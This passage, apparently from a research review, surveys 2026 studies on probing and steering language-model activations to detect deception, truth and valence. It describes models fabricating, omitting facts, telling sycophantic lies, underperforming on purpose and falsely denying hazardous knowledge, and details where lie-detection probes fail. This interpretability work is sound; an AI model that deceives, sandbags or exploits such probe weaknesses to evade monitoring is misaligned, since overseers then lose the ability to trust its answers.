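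Luikham also trained classifiers to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest replies, and these transferred much less evenly between instructed and spontaneous examples. The classifier trained on spontaneous examples correctly labelled 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. The one trained on instructed examples correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. In the instructed data, the label is the kind of lie the prompt asked for, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the request, which is absent from spontaneous examples.

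The directions for the two settings also overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Random directions in a space of this size would typically have similarities within about 0.01 of zero. The partial overlap fits a mixture of shared parts and parts specific to each setting.

Steering tests whether the overlap affects behaviour. Among 29 replies that contained a spontaneous fabrication, subtracting the instructed direction made 28 honest (97%), and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 25 honest (86%). Random directions of the same strength made 35% honest on average, so more than a third of the effect can come from disturbing the model in any direction. With so few replies, the difference between the two trained directions may be due to chance, but both had a much larger effect than the random ones.

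The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception reached an AUROC of only 0.604. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes had succeeded at the same position. A sleeper agent's trigger determines its behaviour before it starts to answer, whereas much of the evidence of spontaneous deception apparently develops during the answer. Developers therefore can't assume from the sleeper-agent result that probes will catch spontaneous deception before the model writes anything.

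### Matching the instruction to the kind of deception

In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether more specific instructions would improve on generic ones, which work imperfectly. They used Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, and wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception with Claude's help. The concealment pair, for example, contrasts being transparent about the basis for a claim with hiding how one knows things. The pair for an overt lie contrasts stating the truth with stating its opposite.

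The rest of the anchor is the same in both groups. After each instruction, the researchers insert a factual statement as the model's reply, leaving out its last five tokens. The probe might receive "The blue whale is the" without the word that makes the statement true or false, so it has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations. These anchors are only partly matched, because they name a kind of deception but don't show the model engaging in it.

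Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC was associated with each factor.

| Choice | Share of variance in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive and pay little attention to content. In their results, the instruction matters far more than the facts, but the design guarantees much of this. Because the same fact follows both instructions, its effect largely cancels out in the contrast, as the subject of a sentence did in the worked example with geography and arithmetic. One of the alternative sets even contained no facts, only the formatting tokens around a reply. The shares also depend on how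 varied the options were. If all the instruction pairs had been close paraphrases, the choice of pair would have explained much less. An effect of the instruction could also come from its wording or the role it assigns, as well as from any intention to deceive.

In an experiment in *Rift* (2026), probes trained on honest and false answers about one subject (geography, science or history) detected lies in the other two with an AUROC of 1.0 in every case. But there were only 12 facts per subject, and the lies all followed the same template. *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned the template. Testing them on other subjects can't rule this out, because the lies there follow the same template.

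Natarajan and colleagues compared three approaches on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies. The generic baseline, which used the same honest-person and deceptive-person instructions as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using separate examples from three of the datasets, did better. Picking the best targeted probe for each dataset did better still, with a mean of 0.797, but the gains varied widely between datasets.

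| Test data | Generic baseline | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a false claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie under pressure | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The baseline scored 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported 0.96 or more for the same kind of behaviour. Their model was nearly eight times as large and gave different replies, so generic anchors that work in one model may be nearly useless in another.

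The score of 0.374 is worse than guessing because the baseline tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Many of these prompts give the model a role that calls for lying. In an example about Boeing, truthfulness conflicts with loyalty, and the baseline probe flagged the truthful reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score truthful replies as deceptive when the role calls for lying. If so, the direction could still be evaluative, but it would track whether the model does what is expected of it in that situation, and a spokesperson's honesty would count as a fault when it was disloyal.

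### How much of the gain comes from choosing the winner

Natarajan and colleagues obtained the figure of 0.797 by running all the targeted probes on each dataset and reporting the one that scored highest on that same dataset. The best of many probes will score above average even if none is truly better than the others. If 16 equally good probes had measured AUROCs that varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest would on average be 0.09 above their mean. The reported gain over the baseline is 0.108.

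This example overstates the role of luck, because the real probes' scores are correlated and most of the datasets contain well over 100 replies. But choosing the best probe for each dataset can also benefit from real differences unrelated to the kind of deception, such as an instruction whose wording suits one dataset. The best single probe had a smaller gain, but it better indicates what a developer could achieve without knowing in advance which probe suits each dataset. A developer would need that knowledge to get the rest of the 0.108.

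Some of the best probes came from instructions that suit the test data. The instruction about dishonesty under pressure gave the best probe for lies about known facts under pressure, and concealment instructions worked best for deliberate underperformance. But with 16 kinds of deception to choose from, it is easy to find a plausible link after seeing which probe did best.

Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted probes might succeed for reasons unrelated to the kind of deception in their instructions. They suggest follow-up work with synthetic datasets that each target one kind of deception. Researchers would then know in advance which probe counts as matched.

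If such a test ranked all 16 probes on each kind of deception, a probe picked at random would reach the top three in about 3 of the 16 cases. The matched probe would have to reach the top three in at least 7 cases to make luck an unlikely explanation. If the cases were independent, chance alone would produce that result about 2% of the time. Beating the generic baseline would be weaker evidence, since unmatched probes might do that too.

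A stronger form of matching is to train on examples from the test dataset itself. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The model's activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies in these datasets, and the targeted instructions recover only part of it. But some of that information may be incidental, because a probe trained this way can use any feature that differs between the honest and deceptive replies. The smallest dataset also has only 54 examples, so its test set would have contained about 11 replies.

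### Anchors that contain actual lies

Anchors can also show a particular kind of lie instead of naming it in an instruction. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on conversations containing fabrications, omissions or exaggerations and tested them on four kinds of deception in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The next table gives AUROCs at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column is for a probe trained on half of each test dataset, using activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

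| Deception in the test data | Trained on fabrications | Trained on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a false claim about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous tasks | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Fabrication anchors thus worked only for the first kind. No kind of lie gave the best anchors for every test, and the ranking changed with the layer. Omission anchors did best at both layers for the denial of hazardous knowledge, which makes sense because the model is withholding something. Mixing the three kinds should bring a probe closer to any direction they share, but the mixed anchors were never the best. This suggests that the three kinds share little, or that what they share doesn't help much on these tests. Moustafa and colleagues did not test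 the differences for statistical significance, so the rankings are tentative.

The AUROC of 0.13 in the table means that the probe usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. If fabrication and denial had separate, unrelated directions, it should have scored about 0.5. Moustafa and colleagues think the model's representation of deception reverses under safety pressure, and that the gap between the training and test data also contributes to the low score.

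A general good–bad direction could also explain the reversal. In this test, the model either admits that it knows how to carry out a dangerous task or falsely says that it doesn't. The lie is the safer reply, so a direction that ran from harmless to harmful would place it on the good side. A probe that responded to the wording of refusals could produce the same reversal. One could distinguish these explanations by testing the probe on false denials about harmless subjects, where lying has no safety benefit, and on honest refusals, which use similar wording but contain no lie.

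### Groups of probes that agree

Natarajan and colleagues also examined whether their targeted probes detect different things. They correlated the scores of every pair of probes across all the test replies and grouped the probes whose scores were most strongly correlated. The analysis included the 16 deception probes and seven controls intended to represent non-deceptive behaviour.

| Group | Correlations within the group |
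|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| Counterfeit | (alone) |
| Controls: clarification, hallucination, ignorance, joke, literal interpretation, privacy, role-play | 0.47 to 0.84 |

In the first group, instructions with quite different meanings produce almost the same probe. Telling a white lie to spare someone's feelings has little in common with forging evidence except dishonesty. The groups also limit what a test on synthetic data could prove. Suppose the probe scores identified the right group but ranked its members at random. The matched probe would then be in the top three half the time in the two groups of six, and always in the group of three and for the counterfeit probe, or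 in 10 of the 16 cases on average. A result well above chance could therefore come from probes that don't distinguish the kinds of deception within a group.

It is less clear what the groups represent. Three of the deception pairs concern fabrication, but each is in a different group. The counterfeit instruction is to "make up fake sources or evidence", the forgery instruction is to fabricate details or evidence, and the hoax instruction is to present invented things as real. Two pairs that resemble sycophancy are also separated. The white-lie pair is in the first group, and the backstabbing pair, which tells the model to adjust its claims to what the listener wants to hear, is in the third.

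The honest halves of the pairs may explain some of this. Four of the six in the first group ask for plain, direct or precise answers, such as "Answer directly and concisely" for evasion, while most in the second group ask for openness or the full truth. The wording of the honest half affects a probe as much as the wording of the deceptive half, so the probes in the first group might partly detect a departure from plain speaking. Natarajan and colleagues also saw the baseline probe flag harmless fiction, which departs from plain statements of fact without deceiving anyone.

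The hallucination control is the most relevant to the idea of a general failure direction. Hallucination is a failure, but its probe grouped with the probes for jokes, privacy and role-play, which are not failures, rather than with the deception probes. If all the probes mainly tracked whether the model was failing, the hallucination probe should have grouped with the deception probes. On its face, this suggests that the deception probes depend more on something specific to dishonest instructions than on failure in general.

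However, the paper gives the wording of the 16 deception pairs but only the names of the seven controls. Claude wrote the controls from a prompt that requested pairs about "non-deceptive behaviors" and listed hallucination as an example. For hallucination, Claude may have contrasted invented answers with accurate ones, which would make a good anchor for fabrication, or a best guess with an admission of ignorance, where neither side is clearly a failure. The controls could also have grouped together because Claude wrote them in a similar style.

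The separate groups are evidence against a failure direction strong enough to dominate all the probes, but a weaker shared direction could exist without changing the groups. As in the worked example, probes can agree only weakly with one another even when a single direction would detect every behaviour moderately well. Finding such a direction would require anchors that show actual hallucinations and actual deception, and a test of how well probes built from each set detect the other behaviour.

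## General and specific directions for truth in the same model

Truth is a good test case for general and specific directions because researchers can write and label true and false statements about almost any subject. For several years they disagreed about whether a language model has one direction for truth or several.

### The earlier dispute

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early kinds of truth probe and found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". One kind, for example, failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, suspected that such probes had learned features that merely correlate with truth, and built simpler datasets to test this. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about what Spanish words mean with over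 95% accuracy.

Wording doesn't explain this kind of transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording of statements about cities and tested it on negated statements about Spanish words. The classifier scored 0.50, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for the original probes. The probes weren't just detecting likely text either. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on some datasets in which false statements are more likely text than true ones. But because all the curated statements were simple and uncontroversial, the experiments couldn't distinguish truth from common belief.

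Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for why truth probes can fail on negated statements. They described two directions, one that separates true from false statements in general and one that reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can pick up both. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the mix of the two depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, which means it almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it transferred well. Researchers who probed different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

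The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes a larger survey, also with mixed results, of about 1,500 probes trained on 18 datasets in Llama-2-13b-chat. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes achieved over 80% of the accuracy of the best probes trained directly on the test datasets. This threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because if the best probe for a two-choice dataset is right 60% of the time, random guessing achieves 83% of its accuracy.

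### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides were partly right. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has directions for truth at every level of generality, from those that work on all subjects to those that work on only one. They tested it mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of truth.

| Kind | Example of a true or ethical item |
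|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "99 < 100" |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 600 true and 600 false claims for each kind except the ethical one. It made claims false in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name, so that no single edit would reveal the label. Each claim then appeared as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact." The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. In these, the user describes an action and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

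To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favoured a particular answer. If the model first chose (A) but switched to (D) when the expert favoured (D), they counted the switch as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest example that had the same question and biography, but in which the expert favoured (A) and the model answered (A).

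The model agrees with the user in both halves, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. It could still succeed by detecting that the user's answer conflicts with the answer the model would otherwise give. The model switched answers only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been confident. The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the model was confident of its answer. Keeping pairs in which its original answer was correct gave similar results.

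In the last dataset, the model receives an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled the true ones as lies.

### Which probes transferred

Each probe did almost perfectly on the kind of data it was trained on, but transfer varied widely.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
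| Any one dataset | The same dataset | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

Probes transferred well among the five kinds of truth, including between the ethical and factual kinds. Transfer to realistic tests of deception, such as concealed insider trading, was good for some combinations and poor for others.

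The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe had learned a mixture of whether a statement is literally true and whether it meets the user's expectation, either of which a probe could learn from inverted labels. In most of the ordinary data the user asks for a fact, so a true statement is also the expected one. A probe that had learned only literal truth would score near 0 on this data, because its training labels were reversed, and one that had learned only expectations would score near 1. The actual score is closer to that of a probe that had learned only literal truth.

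Other probes also perform poorly when a role changes what the user expects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight published probes on them. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Comparing answers within one character prevents a probe from using the instruction to play that character as a clue.

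### Similarity between probes

Mahalanobis similarity gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary more. In a linear fit, it explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across Ying and colleagues' transfer results (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for cosine similarity.

The match is so close partly for mathematical reasons. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, compared each transferred probe with a reference probe trained on the test task. They proved that both its AUROC and its similarity to the reference depend on the separation s, measured in standard deviations. For normally distributed scores, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as in the earlier worked example. If the groups are also equally large and the task is easy for the reference probe, then

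similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

| Separation s | AUROC | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both columns level off at a similar rate, so AUROC is always close to 0.5 + 0.58 × similarity. The relationship held in three models and for subjects unrelated to truth. R² was at least 0.93, except with difference-of-means probes, where it fell to 0.79. Calculating the similarity also requires labelled examples of the target behaviour, and those examples would be enough to measure transfer directly. The R² of 0.98 therefore adds little to what the transfer results show about truth.

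### What joint training can establish

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. They conclude that general directions exist even where probes fail to transfer between pairs of domains.

A single direction separates honest from dishonest examples in every dataset. But such a direction could exist even if the datasets had nothing in common. Suppose there are seven kinds of lie, and each shifts activations by 7 standard deviations along its own direction, at right angles to the others. A probe trained on one kind would have an AUROC of 0.50 on the rest. A probe that pointed equally along all seven directions would separate each kind from honest examples by 7/√7 ≈ 2.65 standard deviations, giving an AUROC of 0.97. On an eighth such kind that wasn't in its training data, it would score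 0.50.

Real separations may be even larger. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte estimated more than 20 standard deviations along the best direction for every task they studied. We therefore can't tell from the joint probe's success whether the model represents sycophantic lying and factual falsehood in a shared way. Transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of a shared representation, because each probe was trained on only one kind. The equivalent test for sycophantic lying would be to train a probe on as many other kinds of lie as possible and test it on sycophantic lying.

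A probe's failure to transfer also doesn't prove that there is no shared signal, since different anchors or prompts sometimes reveal one. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to statements about cities. When they first prompted the model to evaluate the statement, the average AUROC rose to 0.96.

Probes are usually trained to separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones, and they can exploit clues such as answer length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) instead added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers each appeared equally often with both words, so features of the answer alone could not predict the label.

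The table compares the two methods in Gemma-2-2B, using small neural networks as probes, all trained on the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

| Test data | Ordinary labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Across three models, the balanced labels gave better transfer in five of six cases. The two methods also took activations from different tokens, which may explain some of the gain. Linear probes usually did worse than the neural networks, so failing to find one general direction could also mean that the shared signal isn't confined to a single direction.

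### Erasing directions to find the rest

Training a probe on several domains together finds general directions, but a probe trained on one domain usually mixes general and specific ones. Ying and colleagues used two erasure methods to separate them.

Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) trains a probe, removes its direction from all the activations, trains another probe on what remains and repeats. If ŵ is the probe's direction rescaled to length 1, each removal changes an activation x to

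x′ = x − (ŵ·x)ŵ

For example, if ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), then ŵ·x = 3 and x′ = (3.2, −2.4). The new activation has no component along ŵ, so the next probe has to use a direction at right angles to ŵ.

Ying and colleagues' version, Stratified INLP, has two stages. In the first, they trained on all domains together and removed the resulting general directions one by one, then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. In the second, they ran INLP on each domain separately. The first general direction classified 85% of logical claims and 100% of insider-trading examples correctly, with the other domains in between. The first five general directions, at right angles to one another, did well across the domains. Most directions from the second stage did well only on their own domain and were near chance elsewhere.

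The general directions face the same objection as the joint probe, since INLP found them by training on every domain. The specific directions are more informative, because they show that a domain contains information about its labels that doesn't transfer. However, this information may not be about truth. Gemini's false claims may have quirks that differ from domain to domain, and a direction that detected such a quirk would pass the same test.

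LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a label while changing the activations as little as possible. With two groups, it changes x to

x′ = x − δ × [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ)

where δ is the difference between the groups' averages, μ is the overall average and w = Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ the covariance matrix. The fraction measures how far x lies towards one group, and LEACE moves x back along δ by that amount. Afterwards the two groups have the same average, so no linear probe can do better than guessing. INLP may need many rounds to achieve this.

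Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time and trained new probes. Accuracy fell to chance for probes trained on the erased kind, while the others were still almost perfect on their own data. This alone isn't strong evidence of separate directions, because LEACE, the erasure method, removes only one of 8,192 dimensions and the model may carry the same information in several. The transfer results are more informative. After erasure, probes still worked on some kinds of truth they weren't trained on but failed completely on others, depending on which kind was erased and which was used for training.

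The researchers estimated how much of the signal each combination of domains shares. They attributed most of it to combinations of three to six domains, and little to all domains together or to any single domain. Their method penalises the total amount of signal, so it favours shared directions, which can explain several results at once. This may be why they found so little signal specific to one domain, but it makes it more notable that they also found so little common to all.

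### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with these directions. They gave it 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question, they measured how much adding a direction at layer 15 changed log P(correct) − log P(wrong).

Specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were larger, about 0.10 up or down, for questions on which the model was already most confident. The useful directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

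Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is only a combination of specific ones, and that the model uses just the specific ones. The joint-probe example shows how such a combination could detect well without representing anything shared. Another possible explanation is that the test favoured the specific directions, since most of them came from factual datasets and the test questions were factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which fits this explanation. A fairer comparison would also test steering on sycophantic answers and include random directions as a control.

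### Before and after post-training

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model through further training, called post-training. Ying and colleagues compared the two using probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional data. On sycophantic lying, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also more similar in the base models. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

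They suggest that post-training pushes sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other. Post-training also doesn't seem to disturb truth directions in general. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found very similar directions for factual truth before and after post-training, and probes trained on the base model worked about as well on the chat model. Both findings can hold if post-training moves sycophantic lying but leaves factual truth where it was.

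Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, disputes the separation. Pandey's sycophancy probes detected false factual statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, though only 0.61 in a fourth. Training one of the models, Mistral-7B, to resist users' false claims cut its sycophancy from 28% to 2%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.84.

However, Pandey's probes learned a different distinction. Their positive examples were prompts in which the user states a wrong answer, whether or not the model then agrees, and the activations came from the end of the prompt. Such a probe detects the user's error, which is much closer to factual falsehood than the model's agreement with that error is. Pandey attributes the poor transfer in Ying and colleagues' chat models to overfitted probes and recommends difference-of-means directions instead. But an appendix describes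 the successful probes as logistic regression, the method that Ying and colleagues used, so the difference in labels seems a better explanation.

### Why sycophantic lying might stand apart

A sycophantic lie is false and fails the person who asked, so probes trained on truth should have detected such lies if they had captured a general good–bad direction. In the chat models, the probes did little better than chance. A developer who relied on anchors about facts or ethics would miss most of these lies.

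Whether the transfer between ethical and factual truth is evidence for a good–bad direction depends on what the ethical labels mean. The reply "This is wrong" is correct for a cruel action and incorrect for a kind one. If the labels mark correct replies, a probe could transfer to factual statements by detecting correctness, whether or not the model links goodness with truth. If they mark good actions, the transfer would be more direct evidence of that link. Ying and colleagues describe the category as behaviour "generally recognized as ethical", which suggests that the labels mark good actions, but they take the activations from the reply.

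The failure on sycophancy may also have causes unrelated to lying. The sycophantic replies name an option in a multiple-choice science question, while most of the other data consists of simple claims. Difficulty alone can also prevent a probe from transferring. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on whether two cities are both in a given country scored 0.57 when the model had to count such cities in a list of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Testing the truth probes on right and wrong answers to the same science questions, without a user's opinion, would show how much of the failure is due to the questions.

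The model may also have changed its answer for a good reason. Deferring to a physics professor on a physics question is often sensible, and the model switched most often when it was unsure. If its activations represent the professor's answer as probably true, a truth probe should not flag the reply. Restricting the test to confident answers makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Replacing the expert with a user who admits to guessing would give the model less reason to defer. If the truth probes then detected the switches, their earlier failure would have come from deference, not from a separate representation of sycophantic lies.

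## Evidence for a shared good–bad dimension

If a general good–bad direction exists, the truth probes that missed sycophantic lies did not find it. Such a direction could represent several senses of "good". One is valence, or how pleasant a text is. Another is assent, or whether the text endorses or rejects a claim. A third is quality, or whether something is well done or faulty, which covers sound reasoning, correct grammar and proper conduct.

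Suppose a user shares a business plan with no plausible customers and writes, "This can't fail." The model replies, "You're right, it can't fail, and investors will love you."

| Sense | Good end | Bad end | Where the reply falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Pleasant | Unpleasant | Good |
| Assent | Endorses the claim | Rejects the claim | Good |
| Quality | Well done | Faulty | Bad |

Only a direction for quality would flag this reply. A direction for assent would miss it, and so would a valence direction, which would also miss a gushing review of a weak poem. Assent is also ambiguous here, because the model's activations might represent the plan as hopeless while the model writes that it can't fail. Directions for the model's internal assessment and for the assessment it is about to write would then give different readings.

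### One axis for value and truth

The best-known evidence for a shared direction is the Valence-Assent Axis, which Lu and colleagues found with principal component analysis, a method that uses no labels. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

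For example, four activations of two numbers each might be (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). When the diagonal (1, 1) is rescaled to length 1, their projections onto it are 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0, and the squares add up to 16. Their projections onto the other diagonal, (1, −1), rescaled in the same way, are 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41, and the squares add up to 4. The first principal component is therefore the diagonal (1, 1), and it explains 16/20, or 80%, of the variance. Researchers have to work out afterwards what the component represents, which depends on what varies most in the texts they chose.

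Lu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on 175 value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model answered A to support a statement or B to oppose it, or gave a rating from 0 to 9. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. They computed the axis from 134 of the statements, selected so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. At layer 28 of 48, the first principal component explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

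They then computed a valence axis and a truth axis in the same way. The valence axis came from 80 words that the model classified as positive or negative, such as "gain" and "loss", and the truth axis came from 100 statements about alphabetical order that it classified as right or wrong. When they projected the activations for the words onto the valence axis and the original axis, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.964. For the alphabet statements, the correlation between scores on the truth axis and the original axis was 0.995.

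These figures compare scores. The axes themselves are less alike, with their components correlating at 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth. This gap is expected if activations for the two possible answers lie far apart. Suppose activations for "right" and "wrong" form two equal clusters 20 standard deviations apart along the truth axis, with the same variation in every direction within each cluster. Scores along a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.64 to the truth axis would still correlate with the truth axis's scores at 0.993. The figure of 0.995 thus shows that the original axis separates "right" from "wrong" in the alphabet task, but not that the model uses a single axis for value and truth.

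The directions still overlap. In eight models from four families, their direct similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, far above the near-zero values of unrelated directions.

Steering along the axis also changed behaviour in tasks that were not used to derive it. It made Qwen2.5-14B judge news headlines more positively or negatively, and it altered the reasoning the model gave for factual answers. On a question about toads and frogs, the model stressed their differences and answered "No" when steered in one direction, but stressed their taxonomic relationship and answered "Yes" when steered in the other.

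For debatable statements such as "Aliens have visited Earth", the model also generated arguments for whichever side the steering favoured. A second language model classified 66.7% of the arguments as sound at the strongest steering towards opposition and 36.7% at the strongest steering towards support. The choice of statements may partly explain the difference, since it is easier to argue soundly against conspiracy theories and pseudoscience than for them.

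### Whether the axis tracks "yes"

In all these tasks, the favourable verdict (support, positive or right) is also the affirmative one. The axis might therefore track only the model's tendency to answer affirmatively. The correlation with word valence doesn't rule this out, because those activations came from just before the model answered "Positive" or "Negative".

Lu and colleagues checked whether scores on the axis predicted the model's own answers about alphabetical order or the correct answers. The table gives results for five of the eight models.

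| Model | Accuracy of answers | AUROC for the model's answers | AUROC for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69% | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 |

In the three smallest models, the axis predicts the model's answer almost perfectly and the truth much less well, as the objection implies. Qwen2.5-72B is an exception. It answered 22% of the questions wrongly, but its axis separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, so the axis in that model can't be tracking only the answer the model is about to give.

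The objection also can't be that the axis promotes a particular word, because Lu and colleagues computed the axis from answers of A or B, and it also shifted numerical ratings and choices between M and N. When the model was shown two words without a question and chose one, steering strongly affected choices such as "correct" against "incorrect" but had no significant effect on "apple" against "banana". However, "correct" also expresses approval, so pairs like "holiday" and "funeral" would separate pleasantness from approval more clearly.

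A more direct test would be to reverse the question. If a model is given a true statement and asked "Is this statement false?", steering it towards agreeing with the statement should make it answer "no", while steering it towards the word "yes" should make it answer "yes".

On factual questions, steering towards the positive end of the axis produced more "yes" answers even when the correct answer was "no", so the axis doesn't track the quality of the answer. A model that wrongly agrees with a user would probably fall at the same end as one that rightly agrees, which would make the axis a poor sycophancy probe.

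### Valence without a verdict

Researchers can also find a valence direction using texts in which the model isn't judging anything. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 using 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. To reduce confounds, they also removed the main directions in which activations varied on neutral texts.

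The first principal component of the resulting 171 vectors explained 26% of their variance. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, position along this component correlated with rated pleasantness (r = 0.81). The second component explained 15% and partly tracked arousal, the intensity of an emotion (r = 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since simpler models of word meaning would probably show a similar structure. The 26% describes variation among emotions, so its closeness to the 26.3% in Lu and colleagues' study is a coincidence.

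In the later layers, the valence these vectors measure depends on the situation a prompt describes as well as its tone. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and left the cheerful wording unchanged, the score for "terrified" rose in those layers.

The vectors also affect the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from a list of 64 activities, then ranked the activities with Elo ratings, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. An activity's score on the "blissful" vector correlated with its rating (r = 0.71), but the pleasant activities also tended to be harmless. Steering helps separate the vector's effect from that of harmlessness,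 because it changes the activations without changing the activity. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

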